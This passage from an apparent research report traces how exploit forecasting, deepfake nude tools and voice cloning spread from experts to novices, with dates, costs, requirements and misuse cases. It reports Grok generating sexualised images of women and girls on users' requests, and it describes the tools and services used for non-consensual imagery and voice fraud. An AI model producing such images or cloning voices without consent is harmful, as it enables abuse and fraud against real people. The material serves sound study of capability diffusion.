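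Much of EPSS's good performance also comes from predicting attacks that were already under way. Attackers used almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022, about two thirds of all the flaws the sensors had detected them using in six and a half years, so most of these flaws must have been attacked before. Predicting that attackers will keep using a flaw is much easier than predicting when they will start.

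Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, came closer to testing the harder task. They followed 600 Microsoft flaws, some of which later entered the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that entered the catalogue had an EPSS score above 50% at any time before they were listed. The test was small, as only 13 of the 600 were in the catalogue, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). A 50% cut-off is also strict, given that version 3 of EPSS worked best at 36%. But the test may be too generous to EPSS in another way, because some scores may have risen only after the first attack. The date of a listing does not show when attacks began, as *Ties at the Top* (2026) notes.

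The record of attacks is also biased. Most sensors detect only the attacks that someone has written a rule for, and they mainly monitor machines connected directly to the internet. Public code makes a rule easier to write, which probably makes the link between code and attacks look stronger than it is. The sensors count failed attempts too, and they can't distinguish criminals from researchers, although Jacobs and colleagues believe researchers account for little of the activity.

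Published exploit code is becoming a less reliable sign that a flaw will be attacked. VulnCheck counted over 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025 and attributed much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which did not work. Version 5 of EPSS sorts published code better, which may help.

EPSS's main limitation for forecasting when a capability passes from experts to novices is that it has no information about who attacks. It counts an intelligence agency's first use of a flaw the same as a teenager's use of a Metasploit module. A rising score means attacks have become more likely, but the attackers could all be experts.

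### The shrinking time from disclosure to attack

Exploits have been appearing faster for years. Half of the new exploits on the market Allodi studied arrived within 93 days of the flaw's publication, and the delay shrank by about 30% a year. Google's analysts put the average time from a patch to the first exploitation at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The negative figures mean that, on average, attacks began before the patch.

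A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull the average time from patch to first attack below zero, even when most attacks come after the patch. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examined 495 flaws added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23.4% of them on or before the day they were published, down from about 29% in 2025. But the median time from publication to listing also fell, from 120 days to 80.

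The number of very fast attacks has barely changed. About 200 flaws reached the list within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025, while the number of published flaws grew by 45% in half a year. For every 100 flaws published, 1.4 joined the list, down from 2.7 in late 2023. This ratio could rise again because some of the newest flaws will be attacked later.

Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Google figures reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record. Google's analysts attribute the increase to faster exploitation of patched flaws, and think AI may be helping attackers to analyse patches.

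A 30-day forecast has limited use at this speed. CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. EPSS also can't score a flaw until it has a CVE entry, and Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 publicly known flaws without one on 5 October 2026. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who discovered that, with AI agents, even a rumour can be enough to find a flaw before its patch is out. If attackers exploit a flaw that early, the EPSS forecast comes after the attack.

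### What a new capability lacks

EPSS works because attacks on software flaws are numerous, similar and quickly observed. Every flaw on the CVE list has a standard description, and sensors around the world report attacks daily. After 30 days, the model's maintainers know which forecasts were right. They can also check whether attackers use about 20% of the flaws to which the model gives a 20% chance. They could see version 3 slowly become less accurate over two years and replace it.

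Forecasting when a harmful capability will first pass to novices has none of these advantages. The change happens once for each capability, may take a decade and is often impossible to date. The 2019 model's 16 weights were estimated from 921 attacked flaws, but only seven capabilities, including malware kits, face swapping and laboratory biology, have usable histories. These capabilities also differ from one another much more than two flaws in a web browser do.

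Forecasters also lack a starting probability that a capability will pass from experts to novices. In the 2019 model, a published proof of concept raises the odds of attack by the same factor for every flaw, but the resulting probability is 73% for BlueKeep and 3.5% for the median flaw. A forecaster who knew how much a new tool raises the odds of a capability reaching novices would still need to know how likely that was before the tool appeared.

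## Face swapping and fake nude images

The ability to make fake sexual images of real people passed from experts to novices in less than three years. In late 2017, making one required programming skill, a good graphics card and hundreds of pictures of the victim. By the summer of 2020, it required only a phone and a single photograph. A company that sells deepfake detection reported that over 100,000 women had been affected by then. Fakes of politicians made up a tiny share of those counted in the early years, although journalists and politicians had worried mostly about political disinformation.

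### From research papers to FakeApp

Face2Face, a research system from 2016, copied one person's facial expressions onto video of another. Mehta and colleagues call it one of the first methods to do this successfully. The Obama lip-sync video followed in 2017. According to Fortune (2018), the technology had until then been the domain of academics and researchers.

On 2 November 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report for the detection company Deeptrace. The user put actresses' faces into pornographic videos with a home computer and open-source software, and had released the code by December. To swap faces this way, someone trains a program on many pictures of two people until it can draw one person's face with the other's expression and angle. In late 2017 this took hundreds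 of images and days of processing, according to Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*.

Another Reddit user announced FakeApp, the first desktop program, on 8 January 2018, according to Know Your Meme, an encyclopaedia of internet culture. Later that month, The Next Web (2018) said that anyone who could install FakeApp and supply the pictures could now make a fake. Sophos News (2018), a security company's blog, noted that the tools were free and came with instructions for beginners.

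Some people almost immediately used the app on women they knew, according to Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018). One user had copied hundreds of photographs from a classmate's Instagram and Facebook pages, IBTimes UK's *Deepfakes* reported.

In September 2019, 20 months after FakeApp's release, Ajder and colleagues wrote that many desktop programs still required programming knowledge and a powerful graphics processor, which made them unsuitable for amateurs. Tutorials and better menus were making them easier to use. People who couldn't manage the software could pay a website, with prices starting at $2.99 a video. One site needed 250 photographs of the victim and two days of processing. Individual makers advertised custom videos for $30.

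On the five largest sites for sexual deepfakes, 99% of the people shown worked in entertainment, probably in part because of the number of pictures required. Those sites may underrepresent private people, though. Cui and colleagues argue that fakes of private people are easy to miss because they are scattered, circulate less widely and get little public attention.

### Why one photograph became enough

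DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude, went on sale on 23 June 2019. Vice's reporters found that it installed like any other Windows program and made an image with one click in about 30 seconds. The full version cost $50, and a free version covered part of each image with a watermark.

The programmer had trained DeepNude on more than 10,000 nude photographs of women, so users didn't have to train anything. It needed only one photograph because it left the face alone and replaced the clothes with an invented body, whereas a face swap has to recreate a particular person's face from many angles. The results were passable when the picture was sharp, well lit and already showed a lot of skin. Unusual angles or clothing could make it fail completely, and it worked only on women.

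Vice's article brought so many visitors that the website crashed. The makers counted 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users in June, and withdrew the program on the 27th. They said people were too likely to misuse it, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. By then they could no longer stop others from distributing it. Poynter (2019) found the code still available in mid-July, and by September two websites were offering what they called improved versions, from $1 a photograph.

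In 2020 Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, found a bot on Telegram that did the same job. Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) describes it as free, simple and usable on a smartphone. A user sent it a photograph and got a fake nude back within minutes. Paying about $1.50 removed the watermark or skipped the queue, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Rappler pointed out that users no longer needed a graphics card, because the bot's operators supplied the computing power.

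### Image models adapted to one person

Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models that became popular in 2022, gave people with some technical ability much more control. They could adapt a model to a particular person and produce any number of pictures of that person from written descriptions. Most adapted the model with low-rank adaptation, which saves memory and time by training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the original model unchanged.

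*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on a large model-sharing site. Nearly all of them produced lifelike images of a real person, and together they had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux, a newer open-weight model, came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

To see whom the models depicted, the researchers hand-labelled a separate set covering two families of models on two sites. Of the 2,083 models of real people in that set, 96% depicted women.

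These figures don't show how many fake nudes people made. Someone who downloaded a model could make thousands of images with it or none. Hawkins and colleagues read the models' descriptions but did not run the models, for ethical reasons. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and well under 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw". Creators had reason to avoid these tags because the site banned sexual depictions of real people.

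Besides the 20 or so photographs, adapting a model took about 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to online guides. Hawkins and colleagues consider this widely accessible. Cui and colleagues, writing about video models that need the same amount of memory, say it is still out of reach for many users.

The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because only one person has to make each model. The "Celebrity" models were all uploaded by 2,804 people, one of whom uploaded 975. The average model had about 430 downloads. A small group therefore did the training for a much larger one, although downloaders still had to install and run an image generator.

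In December 2025 even that became unnecessary. Users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of women and girls, and the results appeared in the comments (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026).

The table compares what each step required of the user. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Step | Skill | Hardware | Pictures of the victim | Price |
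|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama lip-sync, 2017 | Machine-learning research | – | Nearly 2 million video frames | – |
| Reddit face-swap code, late 2017 | Programming | Computer with a good graphics card | Hundreds | Free |
| FakeApp, January 2018 | Installing software, preparing pictures | Computer with a good graphics card | Hundreds | Free |
| Face-swap websites, 2019 | Uploading pictures | Any computer | About 250 | From $2.99 a video |
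| DeepNude, June 2019 | Installing software | Ordinary computer | 1 | Free, or $50 without the large watermark |
| Telegram bot, 2020 | Sending a photograph | Phone | 1 | Free, or about $1.50 for extras |
| Adapted image models, by 2024 | Following a tutorial | 24 GB of graphics memory | About 20 | Free software |
| Grok, December 2025 | Typing a request | Phone | 1 | – |

Phone apps such as ZAO are not in the table because they offered only fixed clips.

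### When the wave of harm began

Deeptrace counted 7,964 deepfake videos online in December 2018 and 14,678 seven months later, of which 96% were sexual. The four largest sites for sexual deepfakes had more than 134 million views between them. These figures show that an audience existed, but they don't measure how many people made deepfakes. Most of the software was still too difficult for beginners.

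The Telegram bot is the first good evidence of novices causing harm on a large scale. By the end of July 2020, users had publicly shared fake nudes of about 104,852 women, according to ASIS's *Deepfake Bot Creates Pornographic Images of Thousands of Women*. The number of images had grown by 198% since May. If that refers to the running total, the total in May was about 35,000. About 70% of the victims were private individuals. Giorgio Patrini, Sensity's chief executive, told BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea* that one Facebook profile picture was enough.

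Sensity later raised its estimate to more than 680,000. All these figures come from Sensity, which benefits commercially if deepfakes seem common, and news reports differ on whether the 104,852 were women or images. But even a tenth of that number would be hard to explain unless many untrained people used the bot, which required no skill.

Individual cases came earlier. In July 2019, weeks after DeepNude's release, a Singapore newspaper reported that a 27-year-old woman had found a fake nude of herself on a sex forum, made from a clothed photograph she had taken months before.

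The reports from nearly 90 schools date from 2023 onwards, about three years after Sensity's count. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had encountered one. Hundreds of pupils can hear about one picture, so the surveys don't measure the number of victims.

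By October 2024, bots of this kind on Telegram had millions of users, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes* (2024). Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok users made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. "Sexualised" is broader than "nude", so this estimate can't be compared directly with Sensity's count, but it suggests how quickly use can grow when the tool is part of a service people already use.

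Video is now common too, making up 34% of the fakes that Cui and colleagues collected from 4chan in early 2026. Most of the videos were clips of five to eight seconds. Private people were the targets in roughly 60% of the videos and 53% of the images. These two shares are approximate because the software that separated celebrities from everyone else was right 88% of the time in a test on 100 images.

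### What beginners managed in two experiments

Mehta and colleagues tested people on a harder task than making a fake nude image from a photograph. Participants had to make a video of Kevin, a member of the research team, saying a sentence he had never recorded. They received three videos of him, each an hour long, and a six-second clip of someone else saying the sentence. All were university students who had taken at least an introductory course in computer science or a course in visual effects.

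The 39 people in the first study found their own tools. The 29 who returned for the second used two open-source programs that the researchers had chosen, one for the voice and one for the lips, with short tutorials. Both programs ran on Google's computers, so participants didn't need powerful computers of their own.

| Result after two hours | Participants found their own tools | Researchers supplied tools and tutorials |
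|---|---|---|
| Fake video with fake voice | 23.1% | 58.6% |
| Fake video only | 15.4% | 0% |
| Fake voice only | 10.2% | 31.0% |
| Neither | 51.3% | 10.4% |

The share of participants who made nothing fell from about half to a tenth. Anyone stuck for more than ten minutes could ask the researchers for directions. In the first study, half of these requests were about debugging, and one in seven was about finding a tool. Five of the 15 people who made a fake video in that study had used phone apps.

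The supplied tools also improved the quality of the videos. In the first study, five examiners thought only about a quarter of the videos showed a face resembling Kevin's, and that none of the voices sounded like him. A software detector missed 20% of the videos. In the second study, the examiners agreed that the videos looked realistic with the sound off. The voices sounded only vaguely like Kevin, and the examiners could see that the lips were slightly out of sync when they looked very carefully. The software marked every video as suspicious.

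The examiners knew the videos might be fake, which makes people more careful than they are when scrolling through social media. On the other hand, Kevin faced the camera throughout his three hours of footage, and few real victims would have provided footage so easy to work with. The voice software is also old, and cloned voices have improved considerably since.

### Why sexual abuse came before political deception

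A fake that people recognise as fake is of little use for deceiving voters, but it can still humiliate someone. Ding and colleagues observe that early sexual deepfakes were extremely harmful even though they were unrealistic. DeepNude stamped "FAKE" on the images it sold, although users could easily crop the stamp out. Novices could therefore commit sexual abuse with lower-quality fakes than political deception requires.

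In Deeptrace's 2019 count, about 620 of the 14,678 videos were non-sexual. Politicians made up 12% of the people shown on the 14 YouTube channels the company examined. If that share applied to all the non-sexual videos, about 75 would have featured a politician, or about one in 200 of the total. Some of those would have been jokes. Ajder told Tech Times (2019) that the debate was all about politics and fraud while deepfake pornography was already harming many women.

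The best-known political case in Deeptrace's report may not have involved a deepfake. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of public view for months when his government released a video of his New Year's address. Opponents called it a deepfake, and a week later soldiers attempting a coup mentioned his odd appearance. Forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation. People who wanted to mislead voters also had easier methods, such as selectively editing genuine footage.

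Politicians did become targets of fake sexual images. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation that found tens of thousands of such images of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

Deeptrace's figures support the conclusion that political fakes were rare until 2019, but the evidence is limited. The company searched only English-language sources, and it did so before AI video became easy to make, so its figures can't show how common political fakes have become since.

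Demand was the better predictor of what would happen. The first Reddit forum was for making sexual fakes of women, and within three months people were making them of acquaintances. On 4chan in 2026, users requested fakes of private people nearly three times as often as fakes of celebrities. A forecaster who looked at what users were requesting in January 2018 would have predicted the main victims correctly.

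### How forums taught and advertised

For the first few years, anyone who wanted to swap faces needed help, and forums provided it. Deeptrace found 20 communities in 2019. The 13 that published their membership had about 96,000 members in total, with some people counted more than once because they had joined several. Ding and colleagues report that the project page of DeepFaceLab, the leading open-source package, sent users to a site called MrDeepFakes for technical support. That site hosted sexual deepfakes alongside forums for discussing software and the pictures used for training.

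Novices using hosted services no longer needed a tutorial, but they still had to learn that a service existed and where to find it, and forums began to spread that information. Medeiros and colleagues examined six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI images and found 3,683 posts mentioning commercial nudify apps, including 41.5% of the posts in one community. People who discussed the apps were also likely to share referral codes, which suggests that some of the discussion was advertising.

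### Bans and closures

Reddit closed the original forum on 7 February 2018, after it had gained more than 90,000 subscribers. Many of them then moved to MrDeepFakes. DeepNude was withdrawn the following year, but within three months a novice could get the same result from a website for less money and without installing anything.

MrDeepFakes closed on 4 May 2025. Its closure didn't end the supply, though nobody has shown that its users moved to the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied nine months later.

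Most American law deals with images after someone has made them. A federal act requires platforms to take down reported images, which limits their spread but leaves the tools available. The EU has gone further by banning nudification apps. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and is too new to have a measurable effect. Hosted services are the most exposed to it because they depend on app stores, payment companies and advertising. Novices rely on them, so the ban could reduce novices' access even if skilled users keep the models they have already downloaded.

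### Dates and readings for fake images

Face-swapped videos and undressed photographs need separate dates because they reached novices at different times.

| Product | First demonstration | Public code | Packaged tool | Hosted service | Wave of novice harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped videos | 2016 | December 2017 | January 2018 | By September 2019 | Unknown |
| Undressed photographs | By June 2019 | By July 2019 | June 2019 | By September 2019 | By July 2020 |

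DeepNude appeared 13 months before Sensity's July 2020 count, and FakeApp appeared 30 months before it. Both lead times are upper limits, because the wave was already well under way by then. FakeApp's release was also a weaker signal than reporters thought at the time. Users no longer had to program, but they still had to collect and prepare hundreds of pictures.

The clearest warning was the fall in the number of pictures needed to make a fake, from hundreds to one in June 2019. Price would have been little help to a forecaster, because the software was free from the start and the main expense was the graphics card. Tutorials were available within weeks of the first public code, so, as with virus kits, they were not a separate sign that novices were about to succeed.

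In 2019, the same indicators looked like a false alarm for political fakes. Making a fake required less skill, less hardware and fewer pictures than before, but the predicted flood of political fakes had not come. None of these indicators measured whether a fake could fool a suspicious viewer, which was the hardest step in political deception.

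## Voice cloning

Voice cloning software reads out any text in a particular person's voice. Novices have been able to copy other people's voices since late January 2023, when a start-up called ElevenLabs opened a free website that accepted recordings of anyone. The clearest warning for fake nude images was the fall in the number of photographs a user needed. The equivalent for voices, the length of recording needed, was a poor guide to timing because researchers had already cut it to about five seconds in 2018.

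### From 20 minutes of speech to five seconds

At its 2016 conference, Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a program that let a user type words a speaker had never said and add them to a recording in the speaker's voice. One of its developers explained in fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* that VoCo needed 20 minutes of the person's speech, which it cut into tiny pieces and stitched together without deep learning. Listeners mistook the edited recordings for real ones more than 60% of the time, according to Princeton Engineering's *Technology edits voices like text*. However, adding a word to real speech is easier than faking a whole message, and Adobe never put VoCo on sale.

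In April 2017 Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, announced that it could copy a voice from one minute of audio (The Next Web, *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone's voice*, 2017). One of its developers told Digital Trends that one minute was enough because the model searched for similarities between the new voice and all the voices it had already learned. *Baidu voice clone* (2018), a press article, reports that the Chinese company Baidu used ten snippets of up to five seconds each to produce a copy that fooled voice-recognition software more than 95% of the time.

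Later in 2018, *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues) described a system built at Google that needed only about five seconds of recorded speech to clone a voice. The programmer Corentin Jemine published his own version in June 2019 (Synced, *Clone a Voice in Five Seconds With This AI Toolbox*, 2019).

The length of recording required has hardly changed since. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used three seconds for Microsoft's VALL-E. OpenAI's Voice Engine used 15 seconds, according to the company's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). Schneier's *Voice Cloning with Very Short Samples* (2024) pointed to research that used between one and twelve seconds. By August 2026, a free tool could clone a voice in a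 web browser from one spoken paragraph. A Microsoft security employee tried it on his own voice in text/plain's *Attack Technique*.

| Date | System | Recording needed | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Adobe VoCo | 20 minutes | Its developers |
| 2017 | Lyrebird | 1 minute | Anyone, for their own voice |
| Early 2018 | Baidu | 10 snippets of up to 5 seconds | Its developers |
| June 2018 | Google's system | About 5 seconds | Its developers |
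| June 2019 | Jemine's toolbox | 5 seconds | People able to install research software |
| January 2023 | VALL-E | 3 seconds | Its developers |
| January 2023 | ElevenLabs | 5 seconds in the launch notice, over 1 minute on the website | Anyone, for any voice |
| March 2024 | Voice Engine | 15 seconds | Selected partners |
| August 2026 | Free browser tool | A paragraph | Anyone, for any voice |

The length fell 240-fold between VoCo and Google's system, in less than two years, and then had almost nowhere left to go.

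### How a speaker encoder removes the need for training

To clone a new voice with earlier systems, someone had to collect tens of minutes of clean speech, match it to a transcript and train or adjust the model, which took skill as well as time. Jia and colleagues avoided this by dividing the work among three separately trained neural networks.

The speaker encoder comes first. Its training task was to judge whether two recordings came from the same person, using 36 million clips from 18,000 people. To do this well, it had to learn which features of a voice stay the same whatever the person is saying. It turns any recording into a list of 256 numbers, and two recordings of the same person produce similar lists. A second network, the synthesiser, combines this list with the text:

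voice list = encoder(recording)

sound pattern = synthesiser(text, voice list)

The third network turns the sound pattern into audio. None of the three networks has to be retrained for a new voice, so the user only has to supply a recording and type some text. The developers do the difficult work once for all users, much as DeepNude's programmer did for fake nudes.

Training the encoder on more people made the copies sound much more like the real speakers. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters scored the similarity at 2.23 with an encoder trained on 1,200 people and 3.03 with one trained on 18,000. In a separate test, similarity rose from 2.85 with one second of recorded speech to 3.31 with three seconds, then levelled off because the 256 numbers used to represent a voice can hold only limited detail.

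Jia and colleagues concluded that these copies resembled the target speaker "but not well enough to be confusable with a real speaker". Raters gave the copies 3.28 for similarity, a little under halfway between the 2.25 they gave recordings of two different people of the same sex and the 4.67 they gave two real recordings of one person.

### Quality improved after the length stopped falling

VALL-E instead converts sound into a sequence of codes and predicts the next code, as a language model predicts the next word. Given three seconds of someone's voice and a new text, it reads the text in that voice and keeps the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room. Wang and colleagues trained it on 60,000 hours of audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, which they describe as hundreds of times more speech than earlier systems used.

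The next table compares similarity scores on two standard collections of recordings. YourTTS was the best earlier system for copying unfamiliar voices.

| System | Recording used | LibriSpeech: copy / real | VCTK: copy / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system, 2018 | About 5 seconds | 3.03 / 4.33 | 3.28 / 4.67 |
| YourTTS, 2022 | 3 seconds | 3.45 / 4.50 | 3.70 / 4.29 |
| VALL-E, January 2023 | 3 seconds | 4.38 / 4.50 | 3.81 / 4.29 |

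On LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings, the gap between cloned and real speech shrank from 1.30 points to 0.12. On VCTK, which has more varied accents, it was still 0.48 in 2023. Different raters judged the 2018 system, so the comparison across years is rough. YourTTS also had an advantage on VCTK because its training data included most of the test speakers. VALL-E still dropped or repeated some words, but this matters less in a short message because the user can generate it again.

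*VALL-E 2* (2024) reported reaching "human parity". Between 2018 and 2024, cloned voices went from vaguely resembling the speaker to sounding close to the real voice, but anyone tracking only how many seconds of audio were needed to clone a voice would have seen no progress.

### Six days from launch to misuse

ElevenLabs (2023) announced its public test version on 23 January. The company called cloning a voice from five seconds of audio without training "a feat previously unheard of", although Google's researchers had done it in 2018 and Jemine's code had been free since 2019. The quality of the voices was new, as was a website that required almost no work from the user.

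The following Sunday, users of 4chan posted clips in which imitations of celebrities' voices made racist and violent remarks. In one, an imitation of Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*. Joseph Cox reported in Vice that a post containing many of the clips also linked to ElevenLabs. The company acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" on Monday 30 January, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 508* gives as the date of the incident. Other clips imitated Joe Biden attacking transgender people and Bill Gates claiming that a COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023).

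Nobody surveyed the people who made the clips, so their skills are unknown, but the task required no skill. According to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*, a user could upload a one-minute clip and then have the cloned voice read up to 2,500 characters. A report from The Verge in the AI Incident Database described the service as free and without safeguards.

Lyrebird had opened a website to the public more than five years earlier, in September 2017, according to Product Hunt's *Lyrebird* (2017), but no comparable wave of abuse followed. One likely reason is that users had to read out 30 sentences shown on the screen, as The Next Web's *I trained an AI to copy my voice* (2018) explained, so nobody could upload a politician's speech. The copies also had audible glitches. Apple's later iPhone feature for cloning one's own voice similarly asks for 150 random phrases, which takes about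 15 minutes, according to AARP. The amount of audio a product requires can therefore be a safeguard rather than a technical limit, which is another reason to be careful with this indicator.

Jemine's toolbox had no such restriction. It had a graphical interface and a set-up guide, and it gained over 6,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, in about three months. It had 52,392 stars by October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Real-Time-Voice-Cloning*. However, installing it took some technical knowledge, and it was based on the 2018 system, whose cloned voices were only moderately similar to the speaker's.

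### What a cloned voice cost

Before hosted cloning became cheap, companies sold custom voices mainly to businesses and to patients who were about to lose their speech. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2022), a reporter was shocked at how easily she could order a copy of her own voice, but she still had to go through a company and record herself.

| Offer | Price | Left for the user to do |
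|---|---|---|
| Voices for patients, listed by East Kent Hospitals | $100 to €999 | Record one's own voice |
| Custom voice from CereProc | £499.99 | Record one's own voice for a couple of hours |
| Jemine's toolbox, 2019 | Free | Install research software |
| ElevenLabs, first week | Free | Upload a recording |
| Most hosted services, May 2023 | Free to about $5 a month | Upload a recording |
| Clone made to order by criminals, 2023 | $1,000 or more | Name the target |
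| Browser tool, 2026 | Free | Upload or make a recording |

The first two price lists are undated, so they show what the older kind of service cost but not in which year. The 2023 prices come from *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime* (2023), a report by the security company Recorded Future.

Criminals charged $1,000 for voice cloning that was available elsewhere for $5. Their customers included people in Russia and neighbouring countries who could not easily open a paid account, or who wanted a voice in a language the cheap tools handled badly. Several sellers faced complaints that the quality did not justify the price. As with malware kits, a forecaster who relied on the most expensive offer would have misjudged who had access.

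ElevenLabs restricted cloning to paying users within days of the first clips, partly because a payment card helps identify the person behind an account. Recorded Future then saw more criminals selling access to paid accounts and more interest in anonymous alternatives, most of which sounded worse and were harder to use. Its analysts could still easily upload the voices of politicians and executives to ElevenLabs. The 2026 browser tool makes account controls less useful because it runs on the user's own computer, so no company has a record of what it produced. The tool takes one to two and a half minutes to generate a sentence at high quality.

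### Fraud reports and what they can prove

The first widely reported fraud attributed to voice cloning took place in March 2019. The head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary after a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The Wall Street Journal reported the case that August, relying on the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, which did not name the company. No recording has become public. The case is weak evidence of cloning, since a talented mimic could have made the same call, and it provides no evidence that novices could clone a voice.

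Criminals were taking an interest by then. On the forums it monitors, Recorded Future traced the first mention of voice cloning as an attack method to 24 August 2019, two months after Jemine released his code. Until early 2022, forum users mostly discussed it as an addition to other methods, such as faking a caller's number.

The fake Biden calls are much better documented, because the man who made the recording admitted it. In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, voters received calls in which a copy of the president's voice told them not to vote. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. Paul Carpenter, a street magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that he had made the audio in less than 20 minutes for $1, and that a political consultant had paid him $150. Cloning the voice was easier than writing the message and arranging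 the calls, which the consultant knew how to do from his work on campaigns.

Official statistics give little indication of how common fraud with cloned voices is. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) records who a fraudster pretended to be, but not whether software produced the voice. Americans reported losing about $2.6 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2022, $2.7 billion in 2023 and $2.95 billion in 2024. Losses did not jump suddenly after January 2023, but a new type of fraud worth tens of millions of dollars would not be visible in totals this large. Fraudsters were evidently able to pose as friends or relatives by telephone without cloned voices. In 2022, the last year before cheap cloning, the FTC had over 5,100 reports of such fraud, with losses of about $11 million.

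Surveys suggest far more voice-cloning scams than anyone has confirmed. In a 2023 survey of about 7,000 adults by the security company McAfee, a quarter said that they or someone they knew had experienced one. Respondents had no reliable way of telling whether a voice had been cloned, and McAfee sells protection against fraud. To confirm a clone, an investigator needs a recording of the call or a confession, and victims seldom record unexpected calls. Confirmed cases are therefore rare, and their number is weak evidence of how many scams have occurred.

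A fraudster who has cloned a voice also still has most of the work to do. According to Recorded Future, cloning tools in 2023 could not sustain a conversation in real time, so a fraudster had to prepare every answer in advance. The tools worked better against automated voice checks. In February 2023, Cox used five minutes of his own speech to make a clone that passed his bank's voice check and let him see his balance and recent transactions. However, he was attacking his own account, and a bank that also asks for a password or a code would have stopped anyone who had only the voice.

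### Whether listeners can tell

Developers ran most of the early listening tests, and they asked listeners how natural a voice sounded or how similar it was to the original speaker, rather than testing whether it could deceive anyone. Independent researchers have since tested deception directly. In 2023 Mai and colleagues played real and artificial speech to 529 people, who recognised 73% of the fakes. The software in that study was trained on many hours of recordings of one speaker, so the study did not test cloning from a short sample.

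In a 2025 study, Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested voice clones from ElevenLabs. Listeners thought a clone and a real recording came from the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a cloned voice was artificial, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A cloned voice could be harder or easier to detect in a real fraud than in these experiments. Participants knew that some voices were fake and could concentrate on finding them, unlike a parent who receives a frightening call on a poor line. But they were listening to strangers, and a parent knows how their child talks. The experiments support the conclusion that a novice with a hosted service can now produce a voice most strangers would accept. They do not show how often it would fool the person's family.

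### OpenAI's decision to withhold Voice Engine

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022, shortly before ElevenLabs opened its website. OpenAI used the model for the preset voices in its products and, from late 2023, let a small group of partners clone voices with it. One partner used a video recorded for a school project to restore a young patient's speech. In March 2024, OpenAI said it would not release the model widely for the time being, citing the risk of misuse in an election year.

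Partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio to make it traceable. Before any wide release, it wanted a way to check that the speaker had knowingly agreed, and a list of prominent people whose voices nobody could copy.

By then the decision could do little to keep novices from cloning voices. ElevenLabs had been open for 14 months and said it had passed one million registered users by June 2023. The false Biden calls had already happened. Digital Trends' *OpenAI needs just 15 seconds of audio* noted that similar technology had been public for some time.

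There is still a case for withholding Voice Engine, because ChatGPT had a far larger audience than any voice-cloning site and misuse there could have grown as fast as it later did with Grok's sexualised images. OpenAI could limit that growth even though it could not stop novices from gaining the ability to clone voices. It also used the announcement to recommend that banks phase out voice checks, more than a year after Cox had got past one. By then, the US Federal Communications Commission had made AI-generated voices in automated calls illegal, in February 2024, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. That rule does not restrict the cloning tools themselves.

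OpenAI had the model for over a year before describing it publicly, which matters more for forecasting. Its staff could have known in late 2022 that realistic cloning from a short sample was possible, while outsiders were still judging the technology by YourTTS and Jemine's toolbox.

### Dates and readings for voice cloning

Waves of offensive clips and waves of fraud should be dated separately. The first documented wave of offensive clips was on 4chan, but too few frauds have been confirmed to date a wave of fraud.

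| First demonstration | Public code | Packaged tool | Hosted service | Wave of novice harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | June 2019 | June 2019, after a technical installation | September 2017 for one's own voice; January 2023 for anyone's | January 2023 for offensive clips; unknown for fraud |

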